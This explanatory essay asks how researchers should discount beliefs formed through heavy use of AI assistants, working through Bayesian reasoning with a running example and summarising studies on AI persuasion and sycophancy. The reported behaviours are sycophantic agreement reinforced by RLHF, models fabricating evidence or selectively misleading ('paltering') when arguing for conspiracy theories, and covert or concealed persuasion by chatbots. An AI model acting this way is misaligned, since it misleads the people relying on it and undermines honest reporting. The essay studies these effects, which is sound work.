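# How researchers should discount beliefs formed through heavy use of persuasive AI

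## What it means for a belief to be shaped by AI

Researchers now routinely use chatbots and coding assistants built on large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text). They ask these tools for facts, criticism of drafts, and second opinions on predictions about the coming year. They come away with some beliefs they would not otherwise have held. Psychologists have measured how much such conversations change people's opinions, and philosophers have debated for much longer what a person should do on learning where one of their beliefs came from. Both bodies of work bear on how firmly someone should hold a belief that an AI system helped to produce.

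Suppose Ruth, an AI safety researcher, thought a month ago that there was a 50% chance that a safety technique that works on today's models would still work on next year's. Since then she has discussed the question with her AI assistant most days and heard five strong arguments that it will. She checked each one and found no flaws, and she is now nearly certain. She had no other new evidence that month, since she ran no experiments and spoke to nobody who had tried the technique. How confident should she be?

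Suppose a researcher goes from 50% confidence in a claim to near-certainty after a month in which an AI assistant gives her five good arguments for it. If the assistant could have argued just as well for the opposite, her near-certainty is a mistake, even though the arguments are good. But if the arguments are sound, going back to 50% because an AI persuaded her would discard a month of good information.

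### Credence and evidence

A credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0 to 100%. Bayes' rule is the standard rule for how far evidence should move a credence. It is easiest to use with odds, where 50% is 1 to 1. The rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a colleague tries Ruth's technique on a somewhat larger model, and it works. Suppose also that this success had a 90% chance of happening if the technique will hold up next year, and a 30% chance if it will not. The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3. Then

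new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 1 × 3 = 3 to 1,

and odds of 3 to 1 are a credence of 75%. If the test had been so easy that the technique would have passed it 90% of the time either way, the ratio would be 1, and Ruth should stay at 50% however good the result looked.

The same rule applies to arguments. Ruth's evidence includes both the content of the five arguments and the fact that this assistant gave them to her. Hearing five strong arguments in favour should move her less than it did if she was quite likely to hear them even when the technique is going to fail. Discounting an argument means giving it less weight than it seemed to deserve at the time, because of where it came from. This moves the likelihood ratio closer to 1. Over-correction moves it too far and loses sound information. The calculation for Ruth's case needs measurements that come later, but the ratio already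 helps to sort the kinds of influence she may have been under.

### When a belief counts as AI-shaped

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) proposes three conditions for "belief offloading". First, the system's framing, synthesis or recommendation must help cause the person's belief, so that she did more than look something up. Second, she must reason from the belief or act on it. Third, the belief must last, steering her thinking in other settings after the conversation. Ruth already meets the first condition. She will meet the second when she writes a research plan that takes the technique for granted, and the third when she is still doing so six months later.

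Their most useful observation is that a belief can depend on the system in this way and still feel entirely like the person's own. The dependence lies in how the belief arose, which the person may not be able to tell by introspection. Ruth checked the arguments herself, so she would naturally say that she had reached her own conclusion.

The paper is conceptual, with imaginary examples and no estimate of how often any of this happens. Meeting the conditions does not make a belief worse. A student might learn the outline of Kant's ethics from a clear and accurate chatbot, come to find it convincing and go on using it. This would meet all the conditions, and the student might be better off. Ruth therefore has to ask how AI shaped a belief, because knowing only that it did gives her little basis for deciding how much to trust the belief.

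### Four routes

A model can supply facts. Suppose the assistant tells Ruth that a research group tested the technique on models of three sizes, and she opens the group's paper and finds the result there. Her belief about the test is now based on the paper, so she doesn't need to discount it because the assistant led her there. If she doesn't check, she should trust the claim according to how accurate the system has been on such questions, much as she would with an encyclopedia.

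Over-correction is most clearly harmful when a researcher dismisses an easily checked warning because it came from AI. In *On AI for Quantitative Social Science*, the political scientist Rainey (2026) counts using AI too little as a mistake, alongside using it too much. In one of his examples, a paper describes a statistical assumption with the number 2, meaning a variance, but the software treats the 2 as a standard deviation, so the authors run an analysis they did not intend. Rainey thinks a human reader will almost never catch this error and an AI model almost always will. A researcher who dismisses the AI's warning keeps the error, when a minute with the software manual would have shown that the warning was right.

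A model can also argue for a side, perhaps because Ruth asked for the case in favour, or because the system has a lean, meaning a side of an open question that it favours in conversation. Either way, she is getting selected evidence: facts and considerations picked because of the conclusion they support. Each may be true, but a capable system can put together a respectable case for many false claims too, so hearing one is weaker evidence that a claim is true than it seems. A discount is most clearly justified here. It should not be total, because some claims are harder to argue for than others, and Ruth can partly judge that for herself.

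An assistant can also shape a belief by echoing it. Ruth writes that she is starting to think the technique will hold up, and the assistant agrees. Its agreement is evidence only to the extent that it would have disagreed if she were wrong, and the way companies train these systems gives us reason to doubt that it would have.

After a model has learned from text, its developer trains it further, in part through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same message and choose the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to build a second program, the reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer, and then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. If raters favour answers that side with the user, even when the user is wrong, the reward model scores agreement highly and the adjustment makes the chatbot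 more sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that light training on approval makes a model agree more with a user's false belief if the agreeing answers it would already give score higher on average than the correcting ones. To test how often this happens, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the top-scoring reply from increasingly large pools made agreement more common. On the rest, it made agreement rarer, so training on approval can also teach a model to correct people.

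The human choices behind the scores seem to favour agreement less strongly than the theory might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines three large collections of these choices. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, but only by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Ties were the most common result, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. The paper's results on giving a model information about the user are more worrying. When a one-paragraph profile of an invented user was placed directly before that user's message, unwarranted agreement rose by about 7 points on average across 14 models. It rose in every model, by between 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini, though the increase was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile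 from the message. An assistant that keeps notes on Ruth's projects and opinions is in roughly that position. Because the increase varies so much between models, no single discount for agreement can be right for all of them.

The last route is the hardest to notice, because a model can settle choices that the user barely considers. Ruth asks a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs programs by itself) to gather the published tests of her technique and work out how often it succeeded. The agent has to decide what counts as success, whether to include tests on very small models, and what to do with runs that crashed. Ruth sees only the result, "80%". The agent neither argued nor agreed with her, but slightly different decisions might have given 60%. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) says that AI's "distinctive analytical choices could stamp our collective understanding"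 of society. Rainey similarly distinguishes between carrying out a researcher's choices, which AI is plainly good at, and helping to make them, which is more complicated.

The usual checks would not catch much of this. Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 researchers' accounts of a task they had done with AI help. More than half described running the code, but few described automated tests or review by another person. Running a program can reveal a crash but not an odd definition of success. Ruth has no argument to discount here, so her task is to find the decisions and change them. If the 80% holds under other reasonable definitions, it needs no discount.

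### Persuasion and manipulation

People who worry about AI's influence on beliefs often have manipulation in mind, which is more sinister than persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes the two. Persuasion changes people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses that process by deceiving them. On this account, Ruth's assistant persuaded her, provided it did not deceive her.

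Persuasion can mislead even when it is honest. The reasons it offers may be bad, and a one-sided case can leave out the opposing considerations even if every sentence in it is true and open to inspection. Ruth can examine the five arguments she heard, but not the ones she didn't hear. A false statement made without deception can also mislead her, though it isn't manipulation. The distinction between persuasion and manipulation does change the remedy. Someone who discovers a deception has grounds to reject the message and distrust its source from then on. Someone who has been honestly persuaded has the harder job of working out how strong the reasons were. This job comes up often, since experiments show that AI persuasion does sway people.

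### Why researchers, forecasters and lab staff

A member of the public who becomes too sure of something after a chat with an assistant mostly misleads himself. When a researcher like Ruth becomes nearly certain of something, she puts it in a paper, and somebody then uses it in a safety plan. Her readers see how confident she is but don't know about the month of conversations behind it. Officials and funders depend even more directly on forecasters, whose product is the credence itself, because they cannot work out the number themselves. Staff at AI companies help decide which models are safe to release, sometimes after discussing the decision with a model from the same company.

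These people also use the systems a great deal. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 600 scientists, nearly half of whom use some form of AI every day. Springer Nature's *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026) describes a larger survey of 10,480 researchers, nearly half of whom reported frequent use for gathering information and for editing. The share was about 48% among those with under three years' experience and 34% among those with twenty or more. Policy researchers look similar. PolicyViz (2026) summarises a survey of 322 members of their American association, of whom 84% had used a general-purpose assistant for research or analysis in the past year and a third did so daily.

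Coding agents are the AI tools most likely to make choices without the user noticing, and they are spreading fastest. Regular use rose from 20% in March 2026 to 40% in October among the quantitative social scientists surveyed for Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026). *Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025), a secondhand account of a survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, reports that the engineers used the company's model Claude in about 60% of their work, up from 28% a year before. The evaluation group METR had to rethink a trial because a growing number of software developers declined to take part, unwilling to do any of their work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026).

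Heavy use of AI to polish prose would matter little to Ruth's question. The closest look at its use for thinking is *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), which studied over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. The next three figures come from *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), an account of the study by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. About 68% of the scientists had sent at least three messages exploring or refining research ideas. In about 36% of such messages, scientists asked ChatGPT to improve an idea they already had, so it could echo their own views back to them. In about 23%, they asked it to propose the research question itself. The study also found that scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after only about a third of their requests, though some will have checked it elsewhere.

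Most of these samples overstate how much the ordinary researcher uses AI. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the ChatGPT study, relays the objections that everyone in the study was already interested in using AI and that software sorted the messages without anyone reading them. The social scientists in Anthropic's sample had likewise accepted an invitation to a study that offered free access. This bias matters less than usual here because the question concerns heavy users.

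They also tend to consult the same few systems. Guingrich and colleagues point out that most users talk to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, so a change to one model can shift many people's beliefs in the same direction. The research-integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik, whom 许 quotes, fears that scientists who take their ideas from AI will crowd onto the same popular topics. Ruth might test her new confidence by asking five colleagues, and all five might agree with her. If they had all put the question to the same assistant, their agreement would be much weaker evidence than five independent opinions.

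## How far AI arguments move people

Ruth's confidence rose by almost 50 points in a month. Several research teams have told a model to argue for one side and measured how far it shifts people's opinions. A single conversation of five to fifteen minutes typically moves the average person by 10 to 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The average person hardly moves when the model can only bring up its arguments during everyday chats about other things. Ruth's month with her assistant partly resembles both situations.

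### AI against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The researchers preregistered all four, filing their design and planned analysis before collecting data. In the first, participants rated how far they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. They then discussed it by text, usually for about 14 minutes, with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to an AI or a person. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

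AI moved opinions further than skilled human persuaders did. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than the unrelated chat did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. AI also beat the 87 best performers from a 1,154-person persuasion tournament by 5.6 points, ordinary online workers by 8.2 and, in a later experiment, 19 professional canvassers by 5.9. In the main analysis of the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

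People sometimes report changes of mind they don't mean, so the team also measured donations. In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The sums are small, but the AI's lead over the professionals was larger for donations than for opinions.

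Conversations with AI can also change what people do more than what they say they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that such conversations made people 16 to 24 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, depending on the model's strategy. Some of those strategies barely changed how strongly people said they supported the petition. Ruth might therefore check her research plan as well as the number she would give if asked, since the plan may have changed more.

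### Why the amount of information matters

In these conversations, the AI wrote about 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether this difference explained the AI's lead by improving the debaters' performance and slowing down the AI.

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw which of their old conversations had worked, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead. The researchers then limited an AI to messages of about 55 words and a delay of about 92 seconds. The estimated difference in persuasiveness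 between this AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

The AI's lead therefore seems to come from how much information it delivers in the time available. The ordinary AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. But that figure is a correlation between group averages, and slowing the AI changed speed, length and number of claims all at once, so the experiment cannot prove that the claims themselves made the AI more persuasive. Even the slowed AI was as persuasive as coached champions, so the amount of information explains the AI's lead better than it explains why AI persuades at all.

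Hackenburg and colleagues offer three reasons why more claims might persuade more. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one point a particular person finds convincing, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. If each claim is true and relevant and adds a little, Ruth should change her view, and refusing to would be over-correction. But the length of the list is a poor reason to change it. When a human colleague comes up with twelve good points for a proposal, the number is informative, because he might have found only three for a bad one. A model can probably find twelve for either, so Ruth should weigh what each argument shows and give almost no weight to how many there are.

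People also seem to be poor at noticing when the information is wrong. In the same experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier and larger study with the same lead author, had similar findings across more than 42,000 people and 19 models. According to Simon's summary of its main result, models that included more facts persuaded better, while tailoring the answer to the person made little difference. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

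### Whether truth has an advantage

If people can't tell true claims from false ones during a conversation, a model might argue them into a false belief as easily as out of one. The first well-known result was encouraging. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports that when 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it, their belief fell by about 20%. But nobody had instructed a model to argue for conspiracy theories with similar people, so the result could not show whether the truth made the model's arguments more persuasive.

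In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), each of 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). This scale is close to a credence, so the results are easier to apply to Ruth than ratings of agreement with a policy. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for or against the theory. The table gives the average change in belief. An AI system with web search checked the models' claims, and the last column shows how many of the claims supporting the theory it scored as false.

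| Model | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

In every row except the third, the researchers allowed the model to invent evidence. Although 91% of the theories were false, models with that permission raised belief about as well as they lowered it, so arguing for the truth gave no clear advantage on average. A fifth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theory when told to argue for it, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

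The third row gives the results when the model was required to be honest. Arguing against the theories worked about as well as before, but arguing for them lost roughly two-thirds of its effect. Part of the loss came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory. In these, it often began by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it had 64% of the standard model's effect.

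That remaining effect should worry Ruth most. The model misled people mainly with true statements, by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. In the first two experiments, belief still rose by about 11 points in the quarter of conversations where the model's claims were most accurate. Ruth checked her five arguments and found no errors, but most people who heard a careful case for a false conspiracy theory could have checked it and found none either.

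The honest model still moved people much further when it argued for the truth, by 11.0 points compared with 4.6 for the false side, so being persuaded by an honest assistant is some evidence that the claim is true. This advantage is probably smaller on Ruth's question. The public facts about the moon landing or chemtrails (a supposed government programme of spraying from aircraft) strongly support one side. An open research question has real results to quote on both sides, so the wrong side would be easier for an honest model to argue than it is on those topics.

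The experiments contain two other signs that truth has an advantage. When GPT-4o had its safeguards removed, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. People were also more careful in public than in private. When participants in the last experiment wrote an imaginary social media post, hearing the case against a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Hearing the case for it raised that share by at most 9 points, depending on the model, even where private belief had moved by 20. The posts weren't real, but perhaps people hold a claim to a higher standard when they endorse it publicly.

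After the first model argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had probably misled them, and a new AI corrected the first model's false claims one by one. Belief in the theory then fell by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below its starting level. One participant was 49% confident at the start that the government sprays chemtrails to control behaviour, 99% confident after the first conversation and 10% confident after the second.

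The correction came immediately, from a system that had the full transcript and instructions to rebut it. Ruth would have to arrange a similar rebuttal herself. The swing from 99% to 10% within minutes is also a little alarming, because the participant seems to have believed whichever case they heard last. If Ruth asked a second assistant to attack her five arguments and her confidence collapsed, she would learn that she is easily persuaded, but this would only partly show that the arguments were bad.

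### Eight weeks of everyday use

All these participants were paid to discuss a topic with a model instructed to persuade them about it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life. They built a general-purpose chatbot with web search and voice input, and 3,160 registered voters from three American states used it for their own purposes. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. It was told to do this only when the subject fitted naturally, in one or two sentences, and at most once per conversation. Other users had an unmodified chatbot throughout, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

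Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers ordinarily vary, and a change of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.8 large. On the participants' five-point scale, the shifts were 0.05 and 0.49 points. The second shift is about an eighth of the scale's length, close to the roughly 13 points that AI achieved against the debaters.

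The covert version did worse partly because the subject so rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users whom it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers added features to the site halfway through to encourage talk about the economy. The instruction raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those people, its average effect on them was

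0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations,

which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

Those people were also told little about basic income. A typical covert conversation included about 54 words on it, within an answer about something else, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing widened the gap further, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, while the covert mentions were often weeks old. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening to mention basic income within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those it reached rose to 0.14. Those people were not a random group, so this figure is only suggestive.

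An AI system may be less persuasive when it is told to hide its aim. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a shopping assistant instructed to promote certain products. About 61% of customers chose one of them. Telling the assistant to conceal its intent lowered that share to 40.7%. Warning customers in advance and labelling the products lowered it from 61% to 55.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so a warning that the system is promoting something may protect people less than they would expect.

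### Persuasion outside the laboratory

The field experiment supports earlier doubts that laboratory results carry over to the real world. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now buy systems that beat the best human persuaders in experiments, yet sees no evidence that these systems work outside them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks that AI probably does not yet outdo professionals in the real world, but adds that persuasion is much harder to measure than skill at mathematics or hacking. Subtle influence on many people's views would be hard to detect, so the lack of visible cases is only moderate evidence against it.

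The main reason given for doubting that AI will sway elections is that voters seldom talk to chatbots about politics. In one week of September 2026, only about half a percent of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, according to figures that Velez and colleagues quote from Anthropic. This reason does not apply to Ruth, who raised her question herself on most days for a month and paid close attention to the answers.

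In that respect her month looks more like the open conversation, except that nobody had told her assistant to argue for anything, as far as she knows. A smaller test within the field experiment is closer to her case, because it combined a bias that users didn't know about with a topic they were actually discussing. During the four weeks before the main experiment, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health and to steer its web searches towards supporting evidence. For the rest, it gave a balanced account. The hidden bias moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. This test was not preregistered, but the effect was five times that of the eight-week covert campaign.

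If Ruth asked the assistant for the strongest case in favour, the open conversation is probably the best guide. If she asked a neutral question and the model favoured one side, the social media test is a better guide. The figure of 0.034 is of little use in either case, but it suggests that her assistant is unlikely to have changed her views on basic income while helping her with something unrelated, such as a spreadsheet.

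These average effects are all well below 50 points. Some individuals did move that far, including the chemtrails participant, and Ruth had many conversations, while most participants had one. But a change as large as hers is unusual enough that she should consider other causes, including the possibility that the arguments were good.

### Arguing back

AI may influence people partly because of how they behave towards it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's first opinion. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, and they were more persuaded as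 a result.

In pilot studies, participants described AI as less open to persuasion than a person. Many thought it could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. They saw little point in trying to change its mind, so they did not look for objections. When a colleague tells Ruth that the technique will hold up, she probably replies "but what about larger models?", partly to win the argument, and so produces the counter-evidence herself. With an assistant, she may just read the answer and move on.

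Participants did not know whether they were talking to the AI or a debater, so those experiments would miss any extra effect of knowing. Tomaino does not give the size of this effect, and few people have much at stake in the topics used. A researcher whose job is to find flaws in arguments might object to a machine's arguments as readily as to a person's.

However, objecting does not always help. In a study of Boston Consulting Group staff that MIT Sloan summarises, the harder consultants challenged a model's answer to a business case, the harder the model defended it. Ruth's objections are useful because they make her think of evidence that the assistant left out. She learns much less from whether she wins the exchange, since the assistant can always write another rebuttal.

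### How long the effects last

Most of the persuasive effect of AI conversations fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 of their participants after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations was also gone after about four and a half months.

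The effect of the hidden lean on social media also faded, from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 after three weeks, and after nine weeks it was too small to distinguish from zero. For about eight weeks, users remained less inclined to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, a change that faded more slowly than most. The fall in conspiracy belief in the 2024 study lasted better and was still present two months later. Perhaps people who give up a false theory keep seeing facts that support their new view, while people argued into a policy opinion keep hearing arguments against it.

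A change in belief can fade even if it was justified, because people forget good reasons as well as bad ones. If Ruth stopped using her assistant and her confidence drifted back towards 50%, she might have stopped being swayed by a one-sided case, or she might have forgotten five sound arguments. Notes on the arguments would help her tell which had happened.

Ruth also can't count on the effect fading as much as these participants could, because they had only one or a few conversations and she has them most days. Whether the effects of repeated conversations add up is unknown, and Hackenburg and colleagues list it among the questions for future work. In the field experiment, weekly surveys found no growth in the effect over the eight weeks, and people whose conversations gave the AI more openings for the covert argument were no more persuaded. But that argument took up only a stray sentence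 or two, which is a poor test of a month of discussion. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that people stayed partly anchored to their first opinions even after repeated AI arguments. If Ruth writes her near-certainty into a research plan this week, it will remain in the plan even if her belief fades.

### People and questions still to test

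The people in these experiments were mostly online survey workers and registered voters, and they discussed British policy, basic income, conspiracy theories, charity and exercise. None of the experiments recruited specialists to discuss a technical question in their field, or forecasters to discuss an event on which they would later be scored. No participant spent a month with an assistant on a problem they cared about.

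Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments and found that people who used AI often were harder to persuade, and that more educated people were slightly harder to persuade. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, whichever side the model took. The difference in belief between hearing the case for a theory and hearing the case against it was about 39 points in the most persuadable quarter of participants and 17.5 in the least persuadable. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* also links susceptibility to trust in AI, and to a high need for cognition, which means enjoying hard thinking. Many researchers use AI constantly, trust it and enjoy hard thinking, so these results don't settle whether Ruth is easier or harder to persuade than the average participant.

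Knowledge of the subject probably helps a little. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the policy and 5.4 among those who knew more. But the second group was only better informed than other members of the public. A specialist can recognise a misleading comparison that ordinary participants would miss, though she may also find a well-chosen technical argument more convincing because she can follow it.

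The models in these studies also had instructions to argue one side from the start, and in the field experiment and Tomaino's studies that side was always opposite the participant's. An everyday assistant has no such instructions, and sycophancy may make it more likely to take the user's side.

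## What an agreeable model does to confidence

Unlike the models in the persuasion experiments, a sycophantic model takes whichever side the user leans toward. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives an everyday example. If you ask a chatbot whether films are getting longer or it's just you, it will probably agree that they are, and it will probably also agree if you ask whether they are getting shorter.

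A model with a fixed lean pushes all its users the same way, so someone who compared many users could detect the lean. A sycophantic model pushes each user further toward what they already believed, so the average opinion may not move at all. Suppose Ruth began her month with a faint hunch that the technique would hold up, and the model's agreement made her nearly certain. If she had begun with the opposite hunch, she would have ended up nearly certain that the technique would fail.

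The two kinds of influence can use the same means. A sycophantic model often gives reasons for the user's view, and many of them are sound.

### How agreeable current models are

The widest measurement comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They sent 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning, and every decision appeared once with each leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Sycophancy showed no clear trend after 2024. Longer reasoning made little difference in the three models they tested at both the lowest and highest reasoning settings.

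A harder test is whether a model changes its answers when a user repeatedly challenges them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini this way on questions designed to catch common misconceptions. It was 59.6% accurate, compared with 81.9% when its instructions put accuracy before agreement. They also used questions based on a survey of language technology researchers, with the user stating a view first. The model agreed with the user 71.7% of the time, and 54.8% of the time with the accuracy instructions. Ruth's question resembles these survey questions because it is a technical matter on which informed people disagree.

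### Evidence that follows the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths worked out what this habit would do to someone who reasons perfectly but is wrong about where her evidence comes from. The user starts with some data and gives each hypothesis a probability. She picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, and tells the chatbot. The chatbot replies with an example, she updates her probabilities by Bayes' rule, and the process repeats.

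An unbiased chatbot draws its examples from the world, regardless of the user's guess. As she sees more examples, she becomes more confident in whichever hypothesis predicts them best. If the true hypothesis is among those she is considering, she ends up certain of it.

A sycophantic chatbot gives a user examples that would be typical if her guess were true. She mistakes them for a fair sample and updates her confidence accordingly. Her arithmetic is correct, but the examples she sees depend on her guess.

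In Ruth's earlier example, a test had a 90% chance of success if the technique will hold up and a 30% chance if it will not. Starting from 50%, her confidence in the technique rose to 75% after one success, and it would have fallen to 12.5% after one failure.

If Ruth tells the assistant that the technique will hold up, 90% of its examples will be successes. If she tells it that the technique will fail, 30% will be. She is equally likely to say either, so the overall chance of hearing about a success is 60%, and her average credence after one example is

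0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 50%.

On average, a user learns nothing from a conversation with an agreeable model. Batista and Griffiths proved that, for any number of hypotheses, the probability of each one, averaged over many users, is exactly what it was before the conversation.

Individual users' confidence does change, however. Suppose Ruth says that the technique will hold up and asks the model for ten examples. She will typically hear of nine successes and one failure, which multiplies her odds by 3⁹ ÷ 7, to about 2,800 to 1 in favour. If she had said that the same technique would fail, she would typically have heard of three successes and seven failures, and ended at about 30,000 to 1 against.

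Ruth uses the wrong likelihood ratio. Once she has told a fully sycophantic assistant that the technique will hold up, it has a 90% chance of offering an example of success whether or not she is right, so the true ratio is 1 and her confidence should stay at 50%. Her error comes entirely from not knowing how the assistant picks its examples, but United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a simulation in which even ideally rational users spiralled into false beliefs.

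### A game with three numbers

Batista and Griffiths then tested whether people and real chatbots behave like this. They adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960, in which players look for the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. Most people guess something narrow, such as "even numbers going up by two", and check it with sequences that fit, such as 8-10-12. In this version the rule was that all three numbers are even. Every sequence that fits the narrow guess also fits the true rule, so these checks always seem to confirm the guess.

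The 557 online participants played with GPT-5.1. In each of three rounds, they saw a sequence, wrote their guess at the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be correct. The first sequence was always 2-4-6, and the AI supplied the next two. The researchers gave the AI different instructions for different groups.

| How the AI chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
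|---|---|---|
| At random, from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (the default chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the AI had instructions to praise participants but none about choosing sequences, and 11.8% found the rule.

The default chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. To have this effect, the AI only had to leave out the sequences that would have surprised people. It did not need to say anything false, because a sequence such as 8-10-12 does fit the true rule. Confidence fell most in the random group, and most of those people were right to lose confidence because their first guess was wrong.

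Sequences chosen to contradict people's guesses helped only about half as many people as random sequences did. An assistant that always disagrees still chooses its evidence based on the user's guess, so Ruth would gain less from it than from a fair sample of the published tests.

The fivefold difference between random sequences and the default chatbot came from a comparison the study had not preregistered. In a preregistered comparison of confirming and contradicting sequences, the difference in discovery was small enough to be due to chance. About 16% of the random group left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group that saw confirming sequences, so the confidence figures are less reliable than they appear. Because everyone played with an AI, the experiment cannot show whether the default chatbot left people worse off than working alone.

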